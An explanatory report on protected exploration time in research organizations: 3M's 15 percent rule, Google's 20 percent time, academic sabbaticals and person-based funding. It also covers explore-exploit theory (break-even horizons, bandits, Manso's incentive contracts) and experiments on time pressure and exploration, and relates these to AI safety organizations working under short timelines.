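# Protected exploration time and sabbaticals in research organizations

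## What protected exploration time is and the forms it takes

Protected exploration time is paid working time that an organization reserves for work researchers choose themselves. The best-known version is a fixed share of the working week. The manufacturer 3M encourages staff to spend 15 percent of their hours this way, and Google has offered 20 percent. Universities grant the time in longer blocks, as sabbaticals. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, is famous for the freedom it gave some of its scientists, and a few funders support a person for years without asking which projects the money will go to.

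Under all of these arrangements, an organization pays salaries, arranges cover for teaching where needed, and accepts slower progress on assigned work, without knowing what it will get in return. Companies and universities have argued about this trade-off for more than a century. Organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, now face the same choice.

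### What counts and what does not

The definition excludes holidays, since nobody expects work from a person on holiday. It also excludes most training, where the organization has a particular skill in mind. Some American medical research centers offer what Pillinger, Lemon and colleagues (2019), in *Come from away*, call mini-sabbaticals, which are mostly training despite the name. A junior investigator visits another laboratory or takes an intensive course, usually for days or weeks and for no more than six months.

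Protected exploration time differs from an assigned project with long odds because the employee, rather than management, chooses the work. Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, published in 2004 as the company prepared to sell shares, describes both. The founders told investors that they would fund projects with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars. They also encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever those employees thought would most benefit Google.

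Secret side projects, which 3M people call bootlegging, don't count as protected exploration time because the organization has reserved nothing for them. They can, however, lead an organization to permit such work. 3M's *Century of Innovation* (2002), the company's own history, traces the 15 percent rule to the inventor Richard Drew, who developed masking tape in the 1920s in defiance of management. After the tape succeeded, his superiors accepted that technical staff could disagree with them and do some experimenting on their own.

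Permission to explore and protected time for exploring often go by the same name. The same book reports that outsiders used to ask Krogh, a former head of research and development at 3M, how staff could have so much freedom and still meet deadlines. Krogh answered that they would take their 15 percent on Saturdays or Sundays if they had to. An organization that works like this has given up its veto over what people try, which has some value, but it has not given up any working hours.

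### Four forms

*Percentage time* is a fixed share of working hours. Fifteen percent of a forty-hour week is six hours, and 20 percent is a full day. The employee picks the project, but the manager usually keeps some say over when the work happens. 3M, for example, asks staff to coordinate with their managers so that daily duties still get done. 3M's *How to enable innovation in the workplace* describes the 15 percent as an "unwritten rule" and says that seed money follows once a project looks viable. A project may therefore not be formally reviewed until its owner needs a budget.

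*Broad freedom inside a laboratory* does not ration exploration time. The researcher's whole job is loosely defined, and the head of the laboratory keeps the rest of the organization at a distance. Bell Labs is a large example, and the Pro-Fab Lab that Drew later ran at 3M is a small one. The Pro-Fab Lab was staffed with people who had not fitted in elsewhere in the company, and one of its founding members recalled that the engineering department had agreed to leave them alone. The organization controls research mainly by choosing whom to hire and what general field the laboratory should cover.

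A *sabbatical* is a continuous leave from normal duties, usually paid, lasting months or a year. *Research Leaves of Absence*, the current rules of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, gives tenured professors one paid semester after every six in which they teach. They may extend the leave to a year at half salary. Professors on leave stop teaching and administrative work but must keep advising their students. Cambridge also gives one term of leave for every six worked.

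Approval varies widely between universities. At Cambridge, a head of department and a faculty board must both agree, but *How academic sabbaticals are used and how they contribute to research* (Ioppolo and Wooding, 2023) found that this was largely paperwork, with no real judgment of the academic's plans. *Summary of Research on Sabbatical Leaves* (Goltz and Sotirin, 2018) describes a comparison of seven American universities, where practice ranged from granting every approved proposal to granting about half of those submitted. One capped the number on leave at 5 percent of the faculty, whatever the merit of the proposals. All seven wanted a report of one to five pages afterwards, but deans and department chairs rarely scrutinized it, on the grounds that results may take years to appear. The reports did matter when the same professor asked for another leave.

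*Person-based funding* supports a researcher for several years without fixing the projects in advance. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, funds biomedical scientists this way. Reviewers score the applicant's record and promise, and assess the researcher again when the award comes up for renewal. With an ordinary project grant, they score a plan of work, and the researcher is then more or less bound to it. Person-based funding gives researchers wide freedom between reviews, but the awards are hard to win and renewal is not guaranteed.

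| Form | Who chooses the work | Is approval needed? | Blocks or scattered hours | When results are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage time | The employee | Seldom for the topic; often for the timing | Scattered hours, or a day a week | When the employee asks for money or staff |
| Broad freedom inside a laboratory | The researcher, within the laboratory's field | Not project by project; the laboratory head can object | Continuous | Irregularly, or in a general appraisal of the person |
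| Sabbatical | The academic | Yes, though it may be a formality | One block, from a term to a year | In a short report on return, if at all |
| Person-based funding | The researcher | For the person, at the start | Continuous, for several years | At renewal |

A professor who takes one term off in seven is on leave for about 14 percent of all terms, which on paper is nearly the same share of time that a 3M employee gets with 15 percent time. The difference is that the professor gets the time in one block.

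Ioppolo and Wooding interviewed 24 academics, and those with regular sabbaticals valued the absence of interruption most. One described ordinary days as broken into slots of an hour or two. A historian of science said that starting a new project without a sabbatical is impossible, at least in the humanities, because nobody has time to read their way into an unfamiliar field. These interviewees were defending a privilege they enjoy at one rich university, and a chemist with a running laboratory might need long blocks less. Still, their accounts give reason to doubt that six hours a week and a term every few years are interchangeable.

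### Where the practice came from

The sabbatical is named after the sabbath and the rule in Leviticus that fields should lie fallow every seventh year. Harvard usually gets the credit for the academic version, and The Harvard Crimson's *President Changes Time Honored Sabbatical Rule* (1923) confirms that the university adopted it in 1880. Harvard offered a year on half pay, and in 1923 it added the option of half a year on full pay. But Pietsch's *What's happened to sabbatical leave for academics?* (2011) reports that the University of Sydney had already been granting leave of absence since the 1860s. Cornell and Wellesley soon copied Harvard, and Pillinger and colleagues put the number of American institutions with sabbaticals at more than 100 by the early twentieth century.

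3M's start date is harder to pin down, as one would expect of an unwritten rule. The company's history doesn't give a year, but EBSCO, a reference publisher, dates the "15 Percent Program" to 1948. That is consistent with 3M's careers page, which in about 2018 described the custom as "more than 70 years" old. The habit behind it may well go back to Drew. Google's 20 percent is easier to date as a public commitment because the founders set it out in the 2004 letter, though they wrote as if the practice was already running and had produced prototypes.

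### Three benefits that people claim for it

Advocates of protected exploration time tend to offer several benefits at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

The most commonly mentioned benefit is new ideas. Researchers can follow a hunch, learn a technique or enter a field before any funder would pay for it. One Cambridge academic used a sabbatical to move from observational fieldwork to laboratory experiments. But researchers may also use the time for respectable work that isn't exploratory. Another academic spent two terms on a popular book drawing together a large existing literature, and a third, not yet eligible for leave, planned to use it to write up a backlog of old results.

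Universities disagree on whether recovery is a legitimate purpose of a sabbatical. Goltz and Sotirin report on a study of sabbatical policies at 75 colleges and universities, in which several policies referred to "renewal" while others expressly prohibited using the leave as a rest period. Recovery can also conflict with the search for ideas. The research that Goltz and Sotirin summarize includes advice to detach from work during a sabbatical and keep contact with the home institution low, but a researcher who is racing to enter a new field does not detach much from work.

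Organizations also use protected time to recruit and retain staff. According to Goltz and Sotirin, Harvard's original scheme was an incentive to attract professors. 3M describes its 15 percent custom on a page for job seekers. Most of the seven universities compared above required professors to stay for at least a year after their leave.

Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others. A professor may come back rested and publish nothing unusual. A company's 20 percent rule may justify its cost by attracting excellent engineers, even if few of them ever use it and it produces no ideas. It is easier to make the reverse mistake and credit free time for discoveries that are due to recruitment. A laboratory that offers great freedom may make many discoveries because the freedom attracted unusually able people, who might have done just as well on assigned work. This is a selection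 effect, a difference in results that comes from who was chosen rather than what they were given, and it complicates nearly every success story about free time.

### Why an organization would have to reserve the time

Even good managers allow too little unassigned work unless a special rule protects it. The standard explanation comes from James March, a Stanford organization theorist. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, which is trying options whose value nobody yet knows, from exploitation, which is refining and using options already known to work. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same money and staff. If it only explores, it accumulates undeveloped ideas without building any particular competence, and if it only exploits, it gets stuck with a method that is merely adequate.

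March argued that organizations tend toward the second failure. The returns from exploitation come sooner, are more certain, and appear close to the people who did the work, so they can see what they did right. The returns from exploration come later, if at all, and often in another department. An organization that learns from experience will therefore learn to exploit. This tendency reinforces itself, because practice makes people better at the familiar activity, which raises its rewards and makes untried alternatives look worse. Eventually, skill at an inferior method can keep an organization from adopting a better one that nobody has practiced. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, through budget targets, bonus schemes, or the steady removal of slack, meaning time, money or staff beyond what current tasks need.

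Google's founders noticed the same tendency and counted on it to keep the main business staffed. They wrote that most employees "naturally gravitate toward incremental improvements in core areas."

March also built a small simulation of how an organization learns. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty members start with random beliefs about them, and the organization has an official code of beliefs, which starts out blank. In every period two things happen:

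- Wherever a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's position with probability *p*₁.
- The code shifts toward the majority view among those members whose beliefs match reality better than the code does, at a rate that depends on a second parameter, *p*₂.

Everyone eventually agrees, but the shared beliefs may be wrong. Over 80 runs of each setup, the final consensus was most accurate when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly. Members who learn quickly gain at first because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by copying people who deviate from it, and fast learners soon stop deviating.

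March's simulation supports keeping some people who have not adopted the organization's beliefs, which is related to giving everyone free hours but is a different policy. The steps in his argument about drift are plausible, but he did not measure how far real companies drift. Nothing in the paper favors protecting 15 percent of work time over 5 or 40. March does give a reason to think that exploration will shrink if it has to compete every week with work that has a visible payoff, and therefore a reason to set aside some amount of time in advance.

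That reason depends on having enough time for the neglected options to produce results. Short timelines, the expectation that AI able to do most research will arrive within a few years, make this less likely. An idea that needs five years to mature is worth little if the horizon, the time left in which anyone can still use a discovery, is three years. But if existing methods will not be good enough by then, concentrating on them fails too, and a short horizon leaves less time to find better ones.

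## Theory: how much to explore when time is short

Suppose a researcher has a method that works fairly well and is deciding whether to spend two months trying another. The decision depends on how likely the alternative is to be better, how much better it would be, how many colleagues could switch to it, and how long they would have left to use it. A short calculation combines these factors to give a break-even horizon, the minimum time that must remain for the test to be worthwhile.

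### A break-even horizon

Suppose the current method yields *r* units of useful work per researcher per month. Testing an alternative takes one researcher *c* months, during which that researcher produces nothing else. With probability *p*, the test reveals a method that yields a larger amount, *R*, per researcher per month. There are *T* months left, and *N* people, including the tester, can use the result.

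The test costs *cr*, the output that the researcher gives up. If it succeeds, *N* people each gain *R* − *r* per month for the remaining *T* − *c* months. If it fails, everyone carries on with the old method. The expected gain is therefore

*p*(*R* − *r*)*N*(*T* − *c*) − *cr*

and it is positive when

*T* > *c* + *cr* / (*p*(*R* − *r*)*N*).

Say the test takes two months and has a 10 percent chance of tripling a researcher's output from 1 to 3. For someone working alone, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for every month left after the test. Ten such months pay back the two units lost, so the break-even horizon is 12 months. It moves a good deal when a single number changes:

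| Change from the base case | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| None (two-month test, 10 percent chance, one user) | 12 months |
| Ten people can use the result | 3 months |
| The test takes one month | 6 months |
| Adoption takes three months after the test ends | 15 months |
| The current method yields 0.1 instead of 1 | 2.7 months |
| The chance of success is 2 percent | 52 months |

With ten users, the expected benefit is 2 units a month, so one month is enough to make up for the test. An organization has some control over the number of users, since a finding that one person never shares has only one.

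The break-even horizon is proportional to the length of the test, *c*. It is six times *c* for the lone researcher and one and a half times *c* with ten users. An experiment that takes half as long, or software that does half the work, cuts the horizon in half.

A delay of *d* months between the end of the test and its adoption turns *T* − *c* into *T* − *c* − *d*, so it adds *d* months to the break-even horizon. Percentage time causes this kind of delay. A researcher with one free day a week needs ten months to fit in two months of testing. The test takes the same amount of work, but the result comes eight months later, which raises the lone researcher's break-even horizon from 12 months to 20. With a year left and ten users, the expected gain is 18 units if the researcher does the test in one two-month block, but only 2 units if the researcher does it one day a week.

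The case where the current method yields 0.1 matters most for a field that doubts its own methods. A researcher who leaves a nearly useless method gives up almost nothing, so the break-even horizon shrinks toward the length of the test. Two people who agree about the deadline can therefore disagree about whether to explore if one rates the current methods more highly.

A team also has to decide how many tests to run. Suppose ten people could each test a different alternative, all equally promising and independent of one another, and a second success adds nothing to the first. The seventh test then matters only if the other six fail. On the same numbers, all ten people should test at once if five months remain, seven if four months remain, four if three and a half months remain, and nobody if less than three months remain. A team near its break-even horizon can therefore go from testing almost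 everything to testing nothing within a couple of months, though this optimistically assumes that everyone can switch to a new method instantly and for free.

### A smaller amount, but not always a smaller share

Less time means less exploration in total, but exploration shouldn't necessarily take up a smaller share of the time left. The lone researcher's two-month test uses 6 percent of a three-year horizon and 17 percent of a one-year horizon. For horizons just below one year, the right share drops to zero.

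Mathematicians have studied a more general form of the problem, the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, a decision-maker picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. *Regret* is the difference between what the decision-maker earned and what they would have earned by picking the best option every time. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) starts with a simple rule called explore-first. The decision-maker tries each option *m* times, then sticks with the best performer for the remaining rounds.

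With two options and *n* rounds, the choice of *m*, the number of trials, balances two losses. Half the trials go to the worse option, so they lose at most about *m*. After *m* trials, each option's average is off by roughly 1/√*m*, so committing to the wrong one loses about that much per round, or *n*/√*m* in total. The two losses are equal when *m* = *n*^(2/3). This formula omits constants and a logarithmic factor, so it shows only how the number of trials scales with *n*. It gives 100 trials for 1,000 rounds (10 percent) and 25 trials for 125 rounds (20 percent). Cutting the number of rounds to an eighth therefore cuts the trials to a quarter and doubles their share of the total.

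The share can't keep rising forever. Telling apart options whose average payoffs differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, or about 100 when Δ is 0.1. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, a horizon much shorter than that leaves too little time to identify the better option. Guessing also risks less, since a small gap adds up to very little over a few rounds.

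In the secretary problem, the share of time spent exploring stays the same at every horizon. As Ferguson (1989) describes it in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, an employer has one position to fill and interviews a known number of applicants in random order. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far, can't call back anyone already rejected, and counts anyone but the best applicant as worthless. The best strategy is to reject the first fraction *x* of applicants and then take the next one who beats all the earlier ones. When there are many applicants, this finds the best one with probability −*x* log *x*, which is highest at *x* = 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. So the employer should pass over about 37 applicants out of 100, or 4 out of 11.

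Ferguson illustrates the case of eleven candidates with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who considered eleven women for his second marriage and chose the fifth. Instead of following the rule, Kepler interviewed all eleven and, on his friends' advice, went back to the fourth, who turned him down because he had waited too long. A researcher is usually in a better position, because they can return to an old method after a failed experiment.

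The constant 37 percent also depends on the all-or-nothing payoff. *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs* (Bearden, 2006) changes only that assumption. The employer still learns only whether each applicant is the best so far, but gets the chosen applicant's actual value, a random number between 0 and 1. The best rule then skips only about √*n* − 1 applicants, which is 9 out of 100 or 4 out of 25, so the share again rises as the horizon shortens. With 100 applicants, Bearden's formula gives an average value of about 0.91 for skipping 9 and 0.80 for skipping 37. But an employer who skips 9 gets the best applicant only 22 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for one who skips 37. Looking for longer therefore makes more sense for people who need an outstanding result than for people who would be content with a good one.

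These rules all put exploration at the start, when the decision-maker has the longest time to use what it reveals, rather than setting aside a flat 15 percent of every week. Real organizations have some reason to continue exploring later, because they keep meeting new options, while the textbook's list is fixed. They may also not know how long their horizon is. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a rule for that situation, which explores at random with a probability that falls roughly as one over the cube root of the number of rounds elapsed. This rule matches the guarantee of explore-first at every round and doesn't require a known deadline.

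Both rules explore on a schedule, regardless of the results. A better strategy is to alternate between two options and drop one once the evidence against it is clear. The worst-case regret of this strategy grows only as the square root of the horizon, ignoring logarithmic factors. For research, this favors tests that the researcher may abandon early.

### Getting people to explore

A researcher whose contract is up for renewal next year may stick with a method that is sure to produce some result, even if the organization would benefit more from a riskier one. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out what kind of contract would lead the researcher to choose the riskier method.

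Manso begins with one person and two periods. Suppose a conventional method succeeds half the time. A new one looks worse, but a single success with it would raise its estimated chance of success to 70 percent. Under Manso's formula, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance is at least 42 percent. The information gained from trying it makes up for a shortfall of up to 8 points. With more periods, or with a whole team able to use the discovery, a larger shortfall is acceptable, just as a longer *T* and a larger *N* favor testing in the calculation above.

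Manso then adds an employer who sees results but not what the employee did. The employee can use the conventional method, explore, or shirk. Ordinary performance pay, which rewards every success, works well if the employer wants the conventional method, but it discourages exploration because the conventional method is more likely to succeed early. The cheapest contract that gets the employee to explore pays for success in the second period, including success that follows a failure, and pays nothing for an early success on its own.

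As a result, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the exploration is risky enough, the employer may even pay for an early failure, because failure is good evidence that the employee tried something new. An employee could then be tempted to do nothing and collect the payment. To discourage this, Manso's contract reserves a large reward for later success, which a shirker is unlikely to earn.

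Firing has mixed effects for the same reason. The threat of dismissal deters shirking, but it also drives people back to the conventional method, so whether it helps depends on which problem is worse for the employer. Manso also shows that a series of short contracts can't replace one long contract, and that in some cases no amount of pay under short contracts will produce exploration. Feedback is also essential, because an explorer who doesn't know that the first attempt failed can't switch.

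Tolerance for failure is hard to establish just by announcing it. Manso recounts that Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team running them a target failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

Laboratory experiments have since supported the basic prediction, as has *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compared the careers of biomedical scientists. A short horizon, however, weakens the arrangement, because employees put up with early failure when they expect a later chance to earn the reward. If both sides expect the work to end or change radically before then, a promise to reward late success gives little incentive. The organization would have to run shorter tests and give the reward within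 the horizon, or pay directly for well-run attempts. Manso finds that paying for attempts makes sense to the extent that the employer can observe what people did.

### When freedom beats direction

An employer who wants exploration might still prefer to choose the experiments. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares leaving that choice to scientists with leaving it to managers. In the model, a line of research has a fixed number of stages and produces a payoff only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a practical strategy advances the project with probability *p*, while an alternative that scientists may enjoy more does not advance it at all. Scientists who are free to choose follow the strategy they prefer. Managers can require everyone to use the practical strategy, but scientists then want higher pay because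 they dislike losing the choice.

Direction turns out to be better when

*p* × (the value of reaching the next stage) > *z*

where *z* is the extra pay a scientist would want for certainly having to do the less appealing work. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. At the last stage, salaries are trivial beside the prize, and nobody should be working on a pet project. At the first stage, the chance that the other nine will all succeed may be one in a thousand, so that success is worth only about $10 million. If directed scientists cost $200,000 a year and free ones cost $100,000, it may be better to hire the free ones and accept that some will wander off.

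Each completed stage raises the value of continuing, so any period of freedom for scientists should come before managers take over, never after, even if some later stages are much harder than earlier ones. In an eight-stage example, the best plan leaves the first three stages to free scientists and the other five to managers. Handing the project to managers after the first stage lowers the chance of eventual success from 7.8 to 4.4 percent, because the firm pays higher wages and so hires too few people for the early work. The example sets the pay of free scientists at zero, which exaggerates the difference.

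In the basic model, free scientists have no better ideas than their managers. Freedom works better at early stages because free scientists accept lower pay. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence of a pay gap of roughly 20 to 30 percent for new biology PhDs, much less than the double salary in the drug example. An organization that pays the same salary with or without free time gets none of this advantage, unless the free time helps it recruit. In an extended version of the model, freedom has a second benefit, which is closer to what most people have in mind when they defend free time. The alternative strategy sometimes starts a new line of research. Managers ignore these openings because they are too far from a payoff to justify the higher wages of directed scientists.

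In Aghion and colleagues' account of percentage time at 3M and Google, managers have the right to give orders but must spend effort to learn which strategy is practical. When they haven't made that effort, they leave people alone. As a project nears its payoff, learning becomes worth the effort, so managers intervene more often. A firm's promise of freedom is therefore least reliable when the work is becoming valuable. Universities can keep the promise better because their administrators gain little by breaking it.

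A short horizon isn't enough to justify putting managers in control, because progress in the model is measured in stages, not months. If a project is two steps from something useful and the deadline is close, the argument for direction is strong. If no project is that near to success, a close deadline rules out long lines of research but gives managers no basis for choosing among the short ones. Aghion and colleagues assume that a manager who makes the effort can identify the practical strategy, which may be the first assumption to fail in a young field with no agreed methods.

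### Where the calculation could go wrong

The probability *p* is the least reliable number in the break-even formula, because nobody has tested the alternative yet. It therefore helps to solve the formula for the lowest *p* that would justify a test. In the base case, a lone researcher needs a 3 percent chance of success with three years left, 10 percent with one year and 25 percent with six months. With ten users, each of these figures falls to a tenth. If a ten-person team with three years left estimates the chance at 10 percent, it is right to test even if that estimate is thirty times too high. With six months left, the estimate can be at most four times too high.

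A quick first look makes a poor estimate less harmful. Suppose two weeks are enough to rule out two-thirds of the alternatives that would fail. The average test then takes 1.1 months of work instead of 2, and the lone researcher's break-even horizon falls from 12 months to 7.5.

The horizon is also uncertain, and planning around the most likely date can mislead, because the expected gain depends on the average time left after the test. If there is a 60 percent chance of having six months and a 40 percent chance of having three years, a lone researcher should run the test, even though six months would be far too short if it were certain. People with short timelines usually give some weight to longer ones, and that can be enough to make a test worth running.

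The formula also treats every month of output as equally valuable. That suits an organization whose work accumulates, but a group trying to solve a problem by a deadline may care only about whether it succeeds. For example, the lone researcher with ten months left would produce 10 units by staying with the current method. Testing leaves eight months, which yield 8 units if the alternative fails and 24 if it works, an average of 9.6, so under the break-even rule the researcher should not test. That is clearly right if the task requires 9 units, because the current method is sure to succeed and testing cuts the chance of success to 10 percent. But if the task requires 12 units, testing is the better choice, because the current method is sure to fail and testing has a 10 percent chance of success.

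All of this assumes that people use exploration time to explore, but some of the Cambridge academics planned to use theirs for other things. If half the reserved time produces nothing, a two-month test takes four paid months, and the lone researcher's break-even horizon doubles to two years. If that half goes to useful but ordinary work, the organization loses much less, but it gets only half the exploration it thinks it is getting, and tests still take twice as long to produce results.

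## Experiments, diaries and surveys on pressure and exploration

Manso's theory predicts that people will explore if they aren't penalized for early failure and are paid well for later success. Ederer and Manso tested this in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) by having subjects run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, subjects chose from more than six million combinations of location, price, color, and amounts of lemon and sugar, then saw their profit and a comment from customers.

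In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district, and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. Selling sweet, cheap, pink lemonade by the school was the most profitable. But subjects who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other settings before they earned as much as they would have with the old recipe.

The experimenters randomly assigned 144 people to three contracts. One group earned a fixed wage, another kept half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third kept half the profits from the last ten rounds only. Two more groups, with 149 people between them, had the third contract, but the experiment would end early if they made less than 800 francs (the game's currency) in the first ten rounds. One of these groups would receive 250 francs in compensation if that happened. Both groups could reach the 800-franc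 target without leaving the business district.

| Contract | Share of choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Subjects at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of late profits | 82% | 80% |
| Half of late profits, with threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation | 59% | 65% |

The last column leaves out subjects whose experiment ended early. The stands run by subjects paid only for late profits also made the most overall, averaging 111 francs a round, compared with 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under ordinary profit sharing.

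Of these contracts, the fixed wage is closest to protected exploration time as most organizations run it, since employees are paid whether or not their free day produces anything. People on the fixed wage had room to explore, but many did so carelessly. Only 55 percent kept careful track of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those paid for late profits. They also spent less time on each decision, and they varied their recipes almost as much in the second half as in the first, even though they had less time left to use what they learned. They did better than the profit-sharing group at finding the school, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

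Researchers who care about a problem have more reason to take notes than students running an imaginary lemonade stand, so poor note-taking is probably less of a problem in real free time. Among the fixed-wage subjects, those who kept fuller records found the school more often (65 percent versus 47 percent), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The threat of termination removed most of the benefit of paying for late success, consistent with Manso's point that fear of dismissal discourages exploration. Subjects facing this threat explored no more than those on ordinary profit sharing.

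In a smaller experiment, Ederer and Manso tested when exploration is worth paying for. Thirty subjects chose between a mountain that yielded gold half the time and an uncertain one that yielded it either always or never. Each game had two rounds, so subjects who tried the uncertain mountain in the first round could switch in the second. When that mountain had a 35 percent chance of always yielding gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first if they earned a share of the gold from only the second round, but only 9 did if they earned a share from both rounds. The employer made slightly more by sharing only the second round's gold. When the chance was 5 percent, the employer did better by sharing the gold from both rounds, because more than half of the subjects paid only for the second round stayed at home in the first instead of mining.

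### Little time left and little time to think

A close deadline leaves less time to use what exploration finds, which is a good reason to explore less. It can also make people hurry, which might lead them to explore less than they should even when enough time is left. Researchers have studied these two effects separately in experiments with simulated slot machines.

Wilson and colleagues studied how the number of remaining choices affects exploration in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes their task, which has since become standard. The player chooses between two slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices and can have the player try one machine three times and the other only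 once. The player then gets either one free choice or six.

The first free choice is the same in both versions except for how many choices follow it. Players with six choices left were more likely to pick the machine they knew less about. They also chose more randomly, which is a cruder way to explore. So people adjust to the horizon in the direction that is best in theory, without being told to. This doesn't show that they adjust by the right amount, or that they would adjust to a deadline that is two years away and whose date isn't agreed.

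In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) varied the time allowed for each decision while keeping the number of choices per round fixed. Their 99 online participants played 40 rounds of 20 choices among four options. In some rounds they had unlimited time, and in others they had 0.4 seconds per choice and earned nothing if they were late.

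Under time pressure, participants had 40 percent higher odds of repeating their previous choice. Their choices were also slightly less varied, and they earned less. In one condition, all four options had the same average payout and differed only in how much the payout varied. Participants favored the most variable option when they had unlimited time, but less strongly when they had to hurry.

When people had time, they took longer to respond when they were unsure about the options. This suggests that weighing uncertainty takes effort, which people under pressure save by repeating earlier choices. Wu and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to cope with the time limit. But urgency can therefore narrow a search even when the number of remaining choices, and so the value of exploring, is the same.

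Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with a different result, in which people under time pressure, or with other demands on their attention, explored more and made less consistent choices. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* identifies another limitation of this literature. Participants could earn a reward on every choice, so exploring always meant giving up some immediate reward. Protected time is supposed to remove that trade-off, at least for a few hours a week, so these experiments apply more to researchers on assigned work than to researchers with a free day. Researchers also have far longer to choose a project than the 0.4 seconds Wu and colleagues allowed for each choice. Weeks of overload might have a similar effect, but their experiment can't show that.

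### Who decides when to stop exploring

An organization that lets researchers choose their own topics must also decide whether to let them choose when to stop looking for ideas and start finishing something. Kagan, Leider and Lovejoy studied this in *Ideation-Execution Transition in Product Development* (2018) with 118 people at the University of Michigan. Each person had 20 minutes to build a tall structure that would hold up to 16 coins, using ten playing cards and ten paper clips. Participants were paid more the taller the structure was and the more the coins it held were worth.

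In the first phase, builders had plenty of extra cards and clips to experiment with. In the second, they had only the ten of each that they could use in the final structure. Three groups had to switch after 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The fourth group could switch whenever they wanted.

| Switch to the final phase | Built nothing that worked | Average payment | Average payment among those who succeeded |
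|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 4% | $5.17 | $5.39 |
| After 10 minutes | 13% | $6.28 | $7.24 |
| After 15 minutes | 23% | $5.38 | $6.95 |
| When the builder chose | 33% | $3.39 | $5.08 |

Average payments under the three imposed schedules were too close to tell apart, though failures became more common as the experimenting phase got longer. The builders who set their own schedule did worse, earning $3.39 on average against $5.64 for the other three groups combined. Bad timing explains only part of this gap, because they switched after 10.7 minutes on average, almost the same as the halfway group, who earned nearly twice as much. But they made their first attempt to stack coins almost three minutes later than the others.

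Everyone in this experiment was free to choose a design, so the result is not evidence against letting researchers pick their own topics. Kagan, Leider and Lovejoy then ran three more versions with 95 new subjects, all of whom still chose when to switch. Those advised to build and test early averaged $5.53. Those who had to name their switching time before they began averaged $6.07. Those who had to show a structure worth at least a dollar before moving on did best, averaging $6.67. This requirement offset the entire average disadvantage of self-scheduling, although failures remained more common than when the switch was imposed early or halfway through.

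That suggests organizations could easily ask researchers on percentage time or sabbatical for a rough working version by an agreed point. However, people can see immediately that a card tower is wobbly, while a new research method may look useless for months before it works. Requiring a demonstration too early would therefore favor ideas that are easy to demonstrate.

Kagan, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *On Repeat*, studied the freedom to switch back and forth between tasks. Their 638 subjects at a German university played word and search games, each with two parts. In the main word game, based on Scrabble, one board accepted only nouns and the other only verbs. Some players spent six minutes on one board and then six on the other, while others could switch whenever they liked during the 12 minutes. Most players' pay depended on the lower of their two scores.

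After adjusting for differences between players, switching raised the lower score by 14 to 28 percent, depending on the version. It also helped when the experimenters supplied the words, so the benefit didn't come only from thinking of new ones. In that version, players who could switch took words off the board and tried again more often. In a two-part lemonade-stand game, players who could switch tried a wider range of combinations and raised their lower score by about 15 percent. Switching made no difference when the experimenters made the game simple enough that small, steady improvements led to the best answer.

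Switching between the two parts improved the weaker of a player's two results but had no detectable effect on the stronger one or on the total. Improving the weaker result matters for a product that fails if any part fails, but a researcher hoping for one outstanding discovery cares more about the best result, which was about the same either way. When players who did one part at a time started with the easier one, the advantage of switching was smaller and might have been due to chance.

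This experiment gives only limited support for choosing percentage time over a sabbatical. Percentage time makes people alternate between two projects, and Kagan, Jost and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were similar and easy to switch between. The Cambridge academics who wanted long uninterrupted blocks were describing the opposite situation, where switching is hard. Consistent with the card-tower study, players in the 2026 experiment did no better when they decided how much time to give each board than when they had to divide it equally, so the benefit came from being able to switch.

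These experimenters assigned conditions at random, so they could establish that a contract or a schedule changed what people did, which is rare in research on free time. Their results are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a research laboratory. Ederer and Manso put the best location outside the business district, so their game rewarded anyone who left. If the old recipe had been the best one, the same contract would have encouraged people to waste time. Subjects also got their results within seconds or minutes and had no career to protect. Kagan, Jost and colleagues add that sessions this short leave little room for fatigue, which could change how people respond to switching over weeks or months.

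### Time pressure and slack in companies

Diaries get closer to ordinary working life than experiments do. In *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer reported on 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies. At the end of each working day, the employees rated the time pressure they had felt and described an event from that day. The researchers searched the more than 9,000 entries for signs of creative thinking, such as having a new idea or noticing a problem.

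On the days of most extreme pressure, employees were 45 percent less likely to think creatively than on days with less pressure. A day of heavy pressure also predicted less creative thinking on the following two days, which makes it harder to argue that employees simply felt less rushed on days when they were having ideas. A third cause, such as a crisis lasting several days, could still have both added to the pressure and left no time for anything else.

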